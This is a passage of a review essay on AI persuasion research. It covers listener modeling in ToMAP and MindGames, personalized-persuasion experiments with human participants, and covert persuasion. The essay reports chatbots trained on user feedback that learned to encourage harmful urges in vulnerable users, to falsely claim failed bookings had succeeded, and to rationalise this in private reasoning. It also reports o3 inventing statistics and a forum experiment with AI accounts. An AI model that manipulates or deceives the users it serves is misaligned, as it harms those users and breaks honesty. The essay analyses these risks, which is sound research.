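The main measure is the rise in *S* over a conversation, in percentage points, averaged over three listeners and three collections of topics. The Qwen version of ToMAP scored 17.48 and GPT-4o scored 12.54, which gives the headline gain of 39.4%. But GPT-4o wasn't trained for this task. The same Qwen model trained without the objections and attitudes scored 14.60, so modeling the listener added about 20%. Modeling the listener raised the Llama version's score from 21.76 to 24.35, or 12%. The paper's text reports a 26.14% gain over training without listener modeling, which doesn't follow from these averages.

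The benefit also varied by listener. The table averages the three collections of topics.

| Listener | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, plain training | Qwen, ToMAP | Llama, plain training | Llama, ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.5 | 7.7 | 12.1 | – | – |
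| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 | – | – |

Both versions gained between 4 and 5 points with the listener they had practiced on. With Llama 3.1, the plain version of the Qwen persuader did better than ToMAP, and with GPT-4o-mini the two did equally well. With Phi-4, plain training made Qwen less persuasive than it was before training, and ToMAP did only as well as the untrained Qwen. GPT-4o moved Phi-4 by 24.2 points, more than the Qwen version of ToMAP did.

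One possible reason is that the classifier learned from Qwen2.5-7B's answers, so it may misjudge other listeners. But ToMAP also did well against Qwen3-Next. Han and colleagues also give no margins of error for these scores, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

### Objections without attitudes

The ablations suggest that the attitude estimates matter more than the objections. All these scores are for the Qwen persuader and the listener used in training.

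| Version | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 14.7 |
| Trained with objections only | 11.9 |
| Trained with objections and estimated attitudes (ToMAP) | 19.2 |
| Trained with objections and true attitudes | 19.4 |
| ToMAP with both removed after training | 14.5 |

A persuader trained with the objections but not the attitudes did worse than the plain version, which was trained with neither. The plain version increasingly repeated itself as training went on, while both versions with objections kept varying their arguments. Since only ToMAP, which had both objections and attitudes, beat the plain version, having more to talk about probably doesn't explain its advantage on its own. Removing the objections and attitudes from ToMAP's prompt after training lowered its performance to the plain version's level. It had evidently come to rely on them, though the unfamiliar prompt may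 explain part of the drop.

Replacing the classifier's estimates with the listener's true attitudes added only 0.2 points, even though the classifier picked the exact attitude only 60% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Han and colleagues take the small gain as a sign that the classifier is reliable. It could also mean that a rough idea of the listener's attitudes is enough, or that the scores help for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Testing the persuader with shuffled scores would separate these explanations, as the random estimates did in the keeper-and-burglar game, but the ablations don't include that test.

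Giving the same information to untrained models changed their scores by between −0.3 and +1.5 points. GPT-4o improved from 10.2 to 11.7, but a prompt that simply encouraged longer thought raised its score to 12.1. The step therefore did little until the persuader had been trained to use it.

Tracking objections helped most in long conversations. When each side spoke ten times, ToMAP finished 10.6 points ahead of the plain version, which had stopped making progress after the first few turns. Knowing which objections remain probably matters more once a persuader has used up its obvious arguments.

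To check the listener's ratings, human experts read 100 conversations and judged the listener's final position. Their judgments matched the listener's own rating 78% of the time. The ratings therefore fit what the listener wrote, but the listener was a model, and nobody tried to persuade the experts themselves.

### Rewarding a change of mind directly

Training also produced larger gains than prompting in other recent work. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter persuader on simulated listeners with different hidden reasons for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of pressure. After each reply, the researchers asked a copy of the listener whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the listener felt more open to the proposal.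 The persuader never saw the yes-or-no answers, but it received a reward when they became more favorable.

Adding this reward to a reward for the final outcome raised full acceptance from 35.8% to 52.5% of 120 scenarios, a gain of 17 points with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 29. The interval doesn't account for random variation between training runs, since each figure comes from a single run. Rewarding the answers alone produced only 19.2% full acceptance, because many listeners came to view the proposal more favorably but didn't commit to it.

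The trained persuader began about 80% of conversations by asking about the listener's concerns, much as the ToM-SB defenders learned to ask before lying. It had no separate step for writing down what the listener believed. The experiment therefore shows that training on a listener's beliefs helps, which is not quite the same as showing that explicitly modeling the listener helps.

Better predictions of a listener's beliefs don't guarantee better persuasion. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that infers a listener's desires and beliefs before choosing a strategy. An 8-billion-parameter model using this scaffold beat GPT-5 by 22.8% at predicting beliefs. The test measured how well predictions matched labels on existing dialogues, not whether anyone changed their mind.

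### MindGames: working out what to leave unsaid

ToMAP's classifier gives the persuader an estimate of the listener. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a persuader would seek that information itself. Its task, MindGames, is the policy game that o3 later played against a program, and is unrelated to the four-game benchmark of the same name.

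Each of the three policy proposals may raise, lower or not affect each of three things, such as the speed of AI development. The persuader knows all nine effects and the target knows five. Learning two of the four effects it doesn't know would lead the target to choose the persuader's favorite proposal. Learning the other two would lead it to choose a third proposal, which suits the target better.

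In one example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes public trust in AI and dislikes fast development. Counting +1 for an effect the target likes and −1 for one it dislikes, these scores fit the example:

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | +1 | C |
| Also that A slows development and C speeds it up | +1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | +1 | +2 | 0 | B |

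The persuader must therefore mention how A and C affect speed and keep quiet about B. It has eight messages. The program believes whatever it hears. A persuader that discloses *n* of the nine facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ],

because it has to avoid two facts and hit two others. This peaks at 7.5% when *n* is 6. The researchers used a more generous 10% as their standard for chance.

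In the revealed condition, where the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, succeeded in 78% of 200 games, compared with 22% for human persuaders. In the hidden condition, where the persuader had to ask for this information, human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time, while o1-preview was not significantly above chance. Its rate is unclear because comparisons in the paper imply figures from 10% to 20%.

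The model mostly failed by disclosing facts before asking any questions. It disclosed about 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and in about an eighth of hidden games it disclosed too much to still be able to win. It almost never made this mistake in revealed games, so it could hold back facts when it had the information to identify which ones mattered. None of the people had persuaded the target after one message, but 20% had by the third and 29% by the eighth, while the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

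Moore and colleagues then tried four changes to the hidden condition, with 20 games each:

- Describing the target as an automated system, with no mention of thoughts or beliefs, made o1-preview ask somewhat more questions but didn't solve the problem.
- A hint that it might ask what the target knew and liked also led to more questions, without improving its success.
- An example of a perfectly played game, with the questions included, raised its success from about 20% to 60%.
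- A menu that made it choose between asking and disclosing raised its success to 80%, about the same as when it could see the answers.

Because there were so few games, the 95% interval for the last figure runs from 58% to 92%, but the improvement is too large to be luck. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, improved only with the menu. Models without this kind of reasoning sometimes asked about everything in every game and still did no better, because they had trouble using the answers. The problem for o1-preview, as for o3, was getting the answers.

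### People were easier to persuade than the program

In their follow-up with o3, Moore and colleagues used two kinds of human target. Some played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing well, while others acted on their own opinions, which a survey had recorded beforehand. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

| Target | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
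|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own opinions | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

In the hidden condition, o3 almost never persuaded the program but persuaded about half of the people. It asked people about their knowledge or values only 0.4 to 0.6 times per game, compared with 4.7 times for the program. When the researchers fed the role-playing conversations back to the program, o3's messages would have persuaded it only 2% of the time. o3 therefore persuaded people without the planning that MindGames was designed to detect.

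People made the persuader's task easier by volunteering what they cared about. They could also settle a tie in the persuader's favor, whereas the program stuck with its earlier choice. This didn't necessarily hurt people. In 19% of role-playing games, the person's choice served their assigned values better than the program's would have, and it was almost never worse.

But o3 also cited evidence that was not in the scenarios, which listed only the things each proposal would raise, lower or leave unchanged. It told one person that a school lunch plan had been drafted with dietitians, and another that a marine energy project would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%. The program ignored such details, but a person had no way to check them. The published transcripts don't show how often this happened or how much it helped.

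Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may instead have won by flooding its targets with information, but their statistical controls offer little support for this. The number of facts disclosed did not predict success, and longer messages were associated with less success in the role-playing games.

It is harder to say whether o3 benefited from knowing its human targets. Its win rate rose from 43% to 94% when it saw their survey answers, but the second figure is based on 17 wins in only 18 games. The researchers had excluded 78% of the games in that condition because the person's first choice didn't match the values inferred from the survey. With those games included, o3 still beat human persuaders, but its gain from seeing the survey answers was no longer statistically significant. Experiments on personalized persuasion address this question with far more people.

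### When answering objections becomes manipulation

Good teachers often fit their arguments to a student's doubts, so doing this is not unfair in itself. It is harder to say what would make it manipulative. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) questions the usual answer, that manipulation bypasses rational deliberation, because graphic pictures of the harm from smoking may do that without obviously being manipulative.

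*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers a more usable test. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the target's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately undermines honesty, transparency or autonomy. Suppose the persuader answers the objection about Senate votes with an accurate count of how rarely vice presidents have broken ties. The listener can check the count and still decide that the office is worth keeping. Choosing to answer that objection because the listener was wavering doesn't weaken the argument.

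An invented statistic fails the test, even if it answers the objection perfectly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats this as a difficult case because a false reason still appeals to the listener's reasoning, but doubts that it counts as rational persuasion. o3's biodiversity figure is an example. Its target could follow the argument, but only by relying on a made-up number.

True statements can also mislead. A winning persuader in MindGames may say nothing false, yet the target would change its mind if it heard the facts the persuader left out. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) warns that even rational persuasion can do harm when people lack access to important information. In MindGames, the persuader also knows which facts the target is missing and benefits from the target not knowing them. If it leads the target to believe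 that A is the best choice while knowing that B is better for the target, it is deceiving the target by Saad and colleagues' definition.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies a stricter criterion from the philosopher Michael Klenk, under which influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons. ToMAP's reward fits this description closely. It depends only on how much the listener's agreement changes, and the persuader has to defend whichever claim it is given, so training favors good reasons only to the extent that they persuade the listener. In conversations about the same minimum-wage claim, one listener's agreement rose by 0.375, another's didn't change and a third's fell by 0.25, so the reward reflects the listener as well as the argument.

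Defense lawyers also pick arguments for their effect, but an opponent can expose their omissions, and rules forbid them from misleading the court. ToMAP's training enforces no such rule. Klenk's criterion may be too strict for judging a single accurate message, but it identifies a weakness in rewarding attitude change alone.

ToMAP's style doesn't show whether modeling the listener made it more manipulative. According to GPT-4o's labels, ToMAP used more appeals to common ground and more rebuttals in advance than the untrained Qwen model did, and less rhetoric and social pressure. It also used more gradual concession, in which the persuader wins agreement to a mild point and then leads the listener toward a more controversial one. This tactic is fair if each step gives a new reason, but manipulative if it relies on the listener's reluctance to back out. The comparison also leaves out the plainly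 trained version, so plain training might have caused the same changes.

Liu and colleagues suggest asking the simulated listener whether it feels pressured, and penalizing the persuader if it does. This could discourage bullying but would miss lies that the listener finds pleasant. A more direct check would be to correct any false claims after the conversation, supply the facts the persuader left out, and measure the listener's opinion again. Changes of opinion produced by fair persuasion should mostly remain after these corrections, so a trainer could base the reward on the second measurement instead of the first.

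Han and colleagues acknowledge that people could use persuaders like theirs to manipulate opinion or spread misinformation. They promise a controlled release of the models with guidelines for use, and say that users should know when an AI is trying to persuade them and be able to opt out. Disclosure and an opt-out would let people avoid the conversation, but anyone who stays would still have to work out which of the persuader's answers are true.

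## When the party being modeled is a person

ToMAP's listeners were all language models, and the follow-up to MindGames had too few usable games to show whether knowing a real person's views helps an AI system persuade them. Larger experiments on personalized persuasion come closer to testing this. Researchers give an AI system facts about someone, such as their age, party or reasons for an opinion, and measure whether that person's opinion moves further than it would have without those facts. These experiments vary what the system knows about the person but not whether it works out and writes down what the person believes, so they test only part of explicit other-modeling.

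### GPT-4 with a debater's personal details

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 Americans for 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When that opponent was GPT-4, the researchers also prompted it to use these details to make its arguments more convincing.

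Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. If *A* is the final rating, turned around where necessary so that higher means closer to the opponent's side, the outcome is the odds

*P*(*A* > *a*) / *P*(*A* ≤ *a*)

for each level *a* from 1 to 4. Suppose half of the participants would normally end up above 3, which makes the odds 1 to 1. An 81% increase makes them 1.81 to 1, so 64% end up above 3.

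The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal details.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal details | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% in the paper's abstract combines the effects of replacing a human with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal details. The effect of the details on GPT-4 alone is 1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487, an increase of 48.7%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this increase as statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but they later fixed a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The corrected interval is −2.9% to +127.6% (*p* = 0.07), and they no longer conclude that personalization made GPT-4 more persuasive.

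Salvi and colleagues still say that GPT-4 used the details better than people did. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the details helped GPT-4 about 1.8 times as much as they helped humans, with a range from almost exactly 1 (no difference) to 3.1. The researchers also acknowledge that the human debaters had only a few minutes to read the details and work them into an argument.

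GPT-4's writing style was much the same with and without the details. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the details changed which issues it raised, but they didn't measure this. Such a change would resemble the way ToMAP chooses an objection to answer.

### Personal details compared with facts and training

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger test. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

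- **In the prompt.** The model saw the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it.
- **In training.** The model learned from successful conversations, about half of which came with the participant's rating, explanation and nine other facts, including age, ideology, party and trust in AI.
- **In choosing replies.** A second model, called a reward model, predicted which of 12 or 20 possible replies would be most persuasive, with or without the same information about the participant.

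On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect that was 8.5 points without it. No single method added more than 1 point. Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
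| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computation in training (projected) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 | 8.6 |

Two of the eight persuasion strategies in the experiment required the model to attend to the listener. Deep canvassing meant drawing out the person's views before arguing, and moral reframing meant appealing to the person's core values. Both did worse than a prompt simply to be as persuasive as possible. Asking questions first helped the trained defenders in ToM-SB, but here it may have left the model fewer turns for arguments.

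The number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion. Across strategies, each additional claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion, so personal information was worth about as much as one and a half extra claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information produced slightly more inaccurate claims and no gain in persuasion.

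### Why the two results look so different

Since the correction, the two experiments conflict less than their headline results would suggest. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each relevant condition, too few to rule out a very small effect. If opinions after a conversation typically differ by 15 points from what people's first answers would predict, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to a rise of about 5% in the odds, which is well inside the corrected interval.

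The larger experiment also gave its models better information, since a person's own explanation of an opinion is a better guide to their objections than their age or education. A thin profile therefore can't explain the small effect. But conversations averaged seven turns, so even a model without a profile could learn about the person from their replies and adapt. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three stages, so choosing the right argument at the start could have mattered more, and GPT-4 had less chance to recover from a bad choice.

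Other experiments also have mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion and found no evidence that tailored messages or conversations worked much better than one generic message. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), debates with a personalized model persuaded people less than a fixed written argument did. A system that combined personalization with made-up statistics did better than either kind of fixed argument, but it also used several agents, so personalization may not explain the improvement.

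Salvi and colleagues point to the assumption underneath all of this, that different people respond differently to the same message. The value of knowing the listener depends on how true that is. If *y*(*m*, *i*) is how far message *m* moves person *i*, a persuader who knows everyone perfectly gains

average over *i* of [max over *m* of *y*(*m*, *i*)] − max over *m* of [average over *i* of *y*(*m*, *i*)].

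Suppose an argument about cost moves half of the voters by 9 points and the other half by 8, while an argument about fairness moves the first half by 8 and the second by 9. A persuader who can't tell the voters apart moves them by 8.5 points on average, and one who can tell them apart moves them by 9. The gain is only half a point, close to the gain measured in the large experiment.

A lie about where Diana works is different, because it may work fully on one seeker and not at all on another. If half of all seekers believe only one lie and the other half believe only another, a defender that can tell the two kinds apart will fool every seeker, and a defender that can't will fool half of them. That may be why a correct statement of the seeker's knowledge added 43 points in ToM-SB, while people's own explanations of their views added less than one point here. Among real people, the closest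 parallel may be fraud against someone who knows the company's staff.

### More claims in place of a better guess

AI systems now persuade people by text better than expert humans do, apparently without needing to know much about the people they are persuading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several commercial models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

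None of the conditions varied what the AI knew about the person or whether it reasoned about them, so the experiment can't show whether other-modeling contributed. The researchers did vary speed and length. When they held the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, to match the debaters, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the human and AI conditions that number predicted persuasion closely (*R*² = 0.89). However, the researchers had prompted the AI to give information, so these systems were already using the strategy that depends most on volume.

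Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim might persuade people a little further, or a long list might make the case look strong. A third possibility, and the most relevant to modeling other agents, is that more claims give each person a better chance of hearing the one that appeals to them. A persuader who can make 37 claims doesn't have to guess which one will work. If so, a model of the listener should help a persuader more when they have to be brief. An experiment could test this by giving the slowed-down AI personal information about the listener in half of its conversations.

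In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied more on facts. This is weak evidence, because the persuaders chose and reported their own approaches, and they may have turned to listening when facts were failing.

*Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI tries to talk people out of conspiracy theories. A version told to be concise used half as many words and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. An AI that had not been told to persuade, and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

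People weren't good at telling when the AI was wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. A persuader may therefore have little need to work out which lies listeners would catch, at least on topics the listeners don't know well.

### Covert persuasion outside the laboratory

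Persuaders in these experiments had their targets' attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that attention. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

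Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The covert chatbot needed the user's position in order to argue for the opposite side, and that is about the simplest possible model of a person. No group used a chatbot with a richer model of the user, or with no model at all.

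Factors other than secrecy could also explain the difference between the groups. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade someone who rarely brought up economic policy, while the open conversation was entirely about that topic. The open conversation also came last, so its effect may have had less time to fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that five to ten months after participants' conversations with an AI, its effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

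A better model of the user might help a covert persuader find chances to bring up the policy it is promoting, for example by linking it to the user's worries about rent. It might also make the persuasion easier to notice. Velez and colleagues' result shows that reach and attention can limit persuasion however good the arguments are, which is somewhat reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into other tasks. The result applies much less to a system that tries to influence users on the subject they are asking it for advice about.

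Someone has already tried covert persuasion with detailed user models. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes a discontinued experiment in which 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments on an online forum over four months. The system guessed each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts and tailored its replies accordingly. Some accounts invented identities for themselves, and at least some had instructions to ignore ethical concerns. The paper describes the tactics in these comments but has no comparable comments from accounts that did no profiling, so it can't show whether the profiles made anyone easier to persuade. It does show that a system can build such profiles without asking users any questions.

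### Systems that learn which users to mislead

All of these researchers told the AI to persuade. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained chatbots to earn users' approval, without telling the chatbots to persuade anyone. They learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation.

The users were simulated. In each round, a chatbot based on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, replied to thousands of them. Another language model estimated how each user would rate the reply. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process. They used four settings:

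- **Therapy.** Users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and wanted encouragement. The chatbot learned to give it.
- **Booking.** A booking failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to say that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users weren't sure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** Users asked slanted questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

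At first every simulated user rewarded this kind of behavior, which is unrealistic. So in the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made most users reward sound advice and only a minority reward encouragement of harmful behavior. The background descriptions portrayed this minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

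A simplified calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a share *g* of users approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sound advice.

| What the chatbot does | Approval rate | With *g* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 1 − *g* | 98% |
| Encourages everyone | *g* | 2% |
| Encourages only the users who want it | 1 | 100% |

In this setting, a chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would do best by being honest with all of them. Information about the users lets it do better by manipulating 2% of them and staying honest with the rest.

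The chatbots had no separate step for estimating what a user believed, and Williams and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without one. Their result concerns implicit modeling, in which training teaches a system to respond to cues. The targeting appeared even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible, so the cues didn't have to be obvious. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same training.

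When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason privately before replying, it usually justified its harmful replies as good for the user. A written model of the user might therefore look caring to anyone who checked it. Wang and colleagues argued in favor of ReCon that written thoughts make deception easier to supervise. This finding weakens that argument, at least for systems whose training has rewarded manipulation.

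The usual safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, had little effect on the harmful behavior. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but it led the booking chatbot to lie less and more often steer users away from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

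The last result suggests that a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If personal information moved 2% of people by 21.5 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would be 0.43 points, which is what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found. Nothing suggests that this happened in their experiment, but training on feedback can reward a system for finding such people.

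It is unclear how many such people there are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared 49 demographic, political and psychological groups and found that AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points in the 45 where it was statistically significant. The lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue. But these groups are broad, and the comparison measures the AI's advantage over humans, so it doesn't identify people who would be unusually easy to persuade for a system with information about their weaknesses.

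### Stored profiles and flattery

The political chatbot had to infer a user's opinion from a single question. Many assistants now keep notes on their users between conversations, and a note that someone distrusts doctors or admires a certain politician removes the need to infer it. Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that, with a memory function, a user's own feedback could train a system to behave harmfully toward that user's profile alone. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Other users wouldn't see the harmful behavior, and a test with made-up users would probably miss it.

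To flatter a user, a model needs to know what the user wants to hear and have a reason to say it. A profile of the user provides that knowledge, and training on approval can give the model a reason to use it. A profile could therefore increase flattery in a model that already tends to agree with people, even if the model was never trained on profiles. In the political setting, agreement was already high before the feedback training began.

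Measuring flattery takes care because an assistant may agree with a user for good reasons. If a user's notes mention that she is a nurse, the assistant may accept her account of a hospital procedure because she is likely to be right. A fair test would ask the same model the same questions with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with a stranger's profile of equal length. It would score the questions she gets right separately from those she gets wrong. If modeling the user causes flattery, the model would agree with her mistakes more often with her profile than with no profile, and the stranger's profile would not have this effect. The stranger's profile serves the same purpose as the shuffled beliefs in the game experiments.

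### Users are not opponents

Some of the evidence from games also applies to people. In both settings, how a system uses its model of someone depends on the reward. Alon and colleagues' simulated buyer misled the seller only when their payoffs conflicted, and Williams and colleagues' chatbots misled users when winning approval conflicted with the users' welfare. In both settings, deceiving some counterparts also brought more reward than deceiving others, and an agent that could recognize the more rewarding targets did better.

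Effect sizes from games like Werewolf don't carry over to conversations outside the game, because in Werewolf one side wins only if the other loses. When someone asks an honest assistant about a tax form, both have the same goal. Even in political persuasion the goals only partly conflict, since a person who changes her mind because of an accurate fact may be glad she did.

The interventions also differ, since none of the experiments on people in this section compared an AI that used a scaffold like ReCon with one that didn't. We therefore can't treat the 0.43 points from personal information as an upper limit on what a recursive scaffold could add, or use ReCon's 54-point gain for deceivers in Avalon to predict its effect on a voter. A direct test would vary only whether the model had to predict the listener's reaction before replying, and would measure false beliefs as well as changes of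 opinion.

Games in which one side must lie can't measure some uses of a user model. Suppose a patient stops taking antibiotics because she feels better and assumes the infection is gone. An assistant that recognizes this mistake can correct it in two sentences instead of reciting everything it knows about antibiotics. An assistant that remembers that a user's mother has died can avoid suggesting a Mother's Day gift. Both are examples of first-order modeling, and in the second the assistant withholds something without misleading anyone.

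The cue that the therapy chatbot exploited can also be used to help people. A counselor who notices that a client is overdependent would encourage him to see friends, make his own decisions and perhaps find other help. The chatbot detected much the same thing in a user and encouraged him to do what would hurt him, because that earned a better rating. Without any information about its users, it couldn't have singled him out or taken extra care with him.

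## Publishing the methods and letting AI systems model their users

Anyone can look up how to build most of the agents described so far. Wang and colleagues printed ReCon's prompts in an appendix, as Nakamori and colleagues did with the strategy prompts for their Werewolf agents. Other teams released code, data or trained models, and two of them built detectors. Saad and colleagues trained one on their AVCORP games. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, GRAIL, an Avalon player designed to work out who is evil.

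| System | Made public | Reason or precaution given |
|---|---|---|
| ReCon (Avalon) | Prompts | Good players gain more than evil ones; users should act responsibly |
| Suspicion-Agent (poker) | Code and game records | Helps others understand language models and build better players |
| ToMAP (persuasion) | Code, with a controlled release of the models promised | Usage guidelines, disclosure to users and an opt-out |
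| ToM-SB (planting false beliefs) | Code and data | Models can already mislead; all work on active defenses shares the risk |
| AVCORP (detection) | Games, code and trained detector | The theory of deception it uses was already in print |
| GRAIL (detection) | Code, models and game records | Supports research on social reasoning |

Of the researchers discussed here, only Han and colleagues, who built ToMAP, propose protections for the persuader's audience. They also discourage experiments that hide the AI's identity, because participants' opinions might not shift back. Wang and colleagues base their argument on the claim that the good side gains more from ReCon, but the evidence for that claim is weak.

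### A prompt, a training recipe and trained weights

A prompt works with any model that can follow it, and more models can every year. When Wang and colleagues tried Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, it consistently failed to mark its votes in the format that ReCon requires. ChatGPT and Claude used the format correctly more than 90% of the time. Current open models follow such instructions easily, so the same appendix is more useful now to someone who wants to deceive than when it was published.

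Rahimirad and colleagues ran ReCon on GPT-4.1, a model released a year and a half after ReCon. Each evil team played 80 games of six-player Avalon, without special roles, against four kinds of good team. Evil teams with ReCon won 75% of these games, compared with 46% for DeepSeek-R1 and 36% for o4-mini, two reasoning models without the scaffold. The language models differed, so ReCon may not explain the gap, but producing the strongest deceivers in the study required no additional training.

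A training recipe consists of code, practice scenarios and rewards. It takes more work to use than a prompt but can produce skills that a prompt doesn't. Information about the listener barely helped ToMAP's base model until Han and colleagues trained the model to use it. Saad and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter detector in 25 to 35 hours on a single data-center GPU. Training a persuader also requires a second model for it to practice on, but a small company could probably afford that setup.

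Anyone who has a persuader's trained weights can use it with almost no further work. A 3-billion-parameter persuader runs on an ordinary laptop, where no provider can refuse a request or notice a pattern of abuse, and nobody can recall the file once people have copied it. It therefore makes sense for Han and colleagues to control the weights, as they plan to, but this protects less than it seems to. Their code and the two models they started from are public, so anyone with the skill and a few GPUs can try to reproduce the persuader.

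### The case for open release

Together, the researchers' justifications and the usual case for open science make an argument with three premises: people could easily reinvent these methods, models deceive anyway, and defenders also gain from publication. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) offers a way to test this argument. In their account, publication helps attackers to the extent that they would not have found the knowledge on their own and can use it. It helps defenders to the extent that a remedy exists and they can spread it easily.

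The premise about reinvention holds for prompts. In September and October 2023, two teams published scaffolds with first- and second-order steps, one for poker and one for Avalon. It is easy to think of asking a model how its listener will take a sentence. Newer models also use some of these tactics unprompted. GPT-5.1, for example, let early quests succeed to earn trust.

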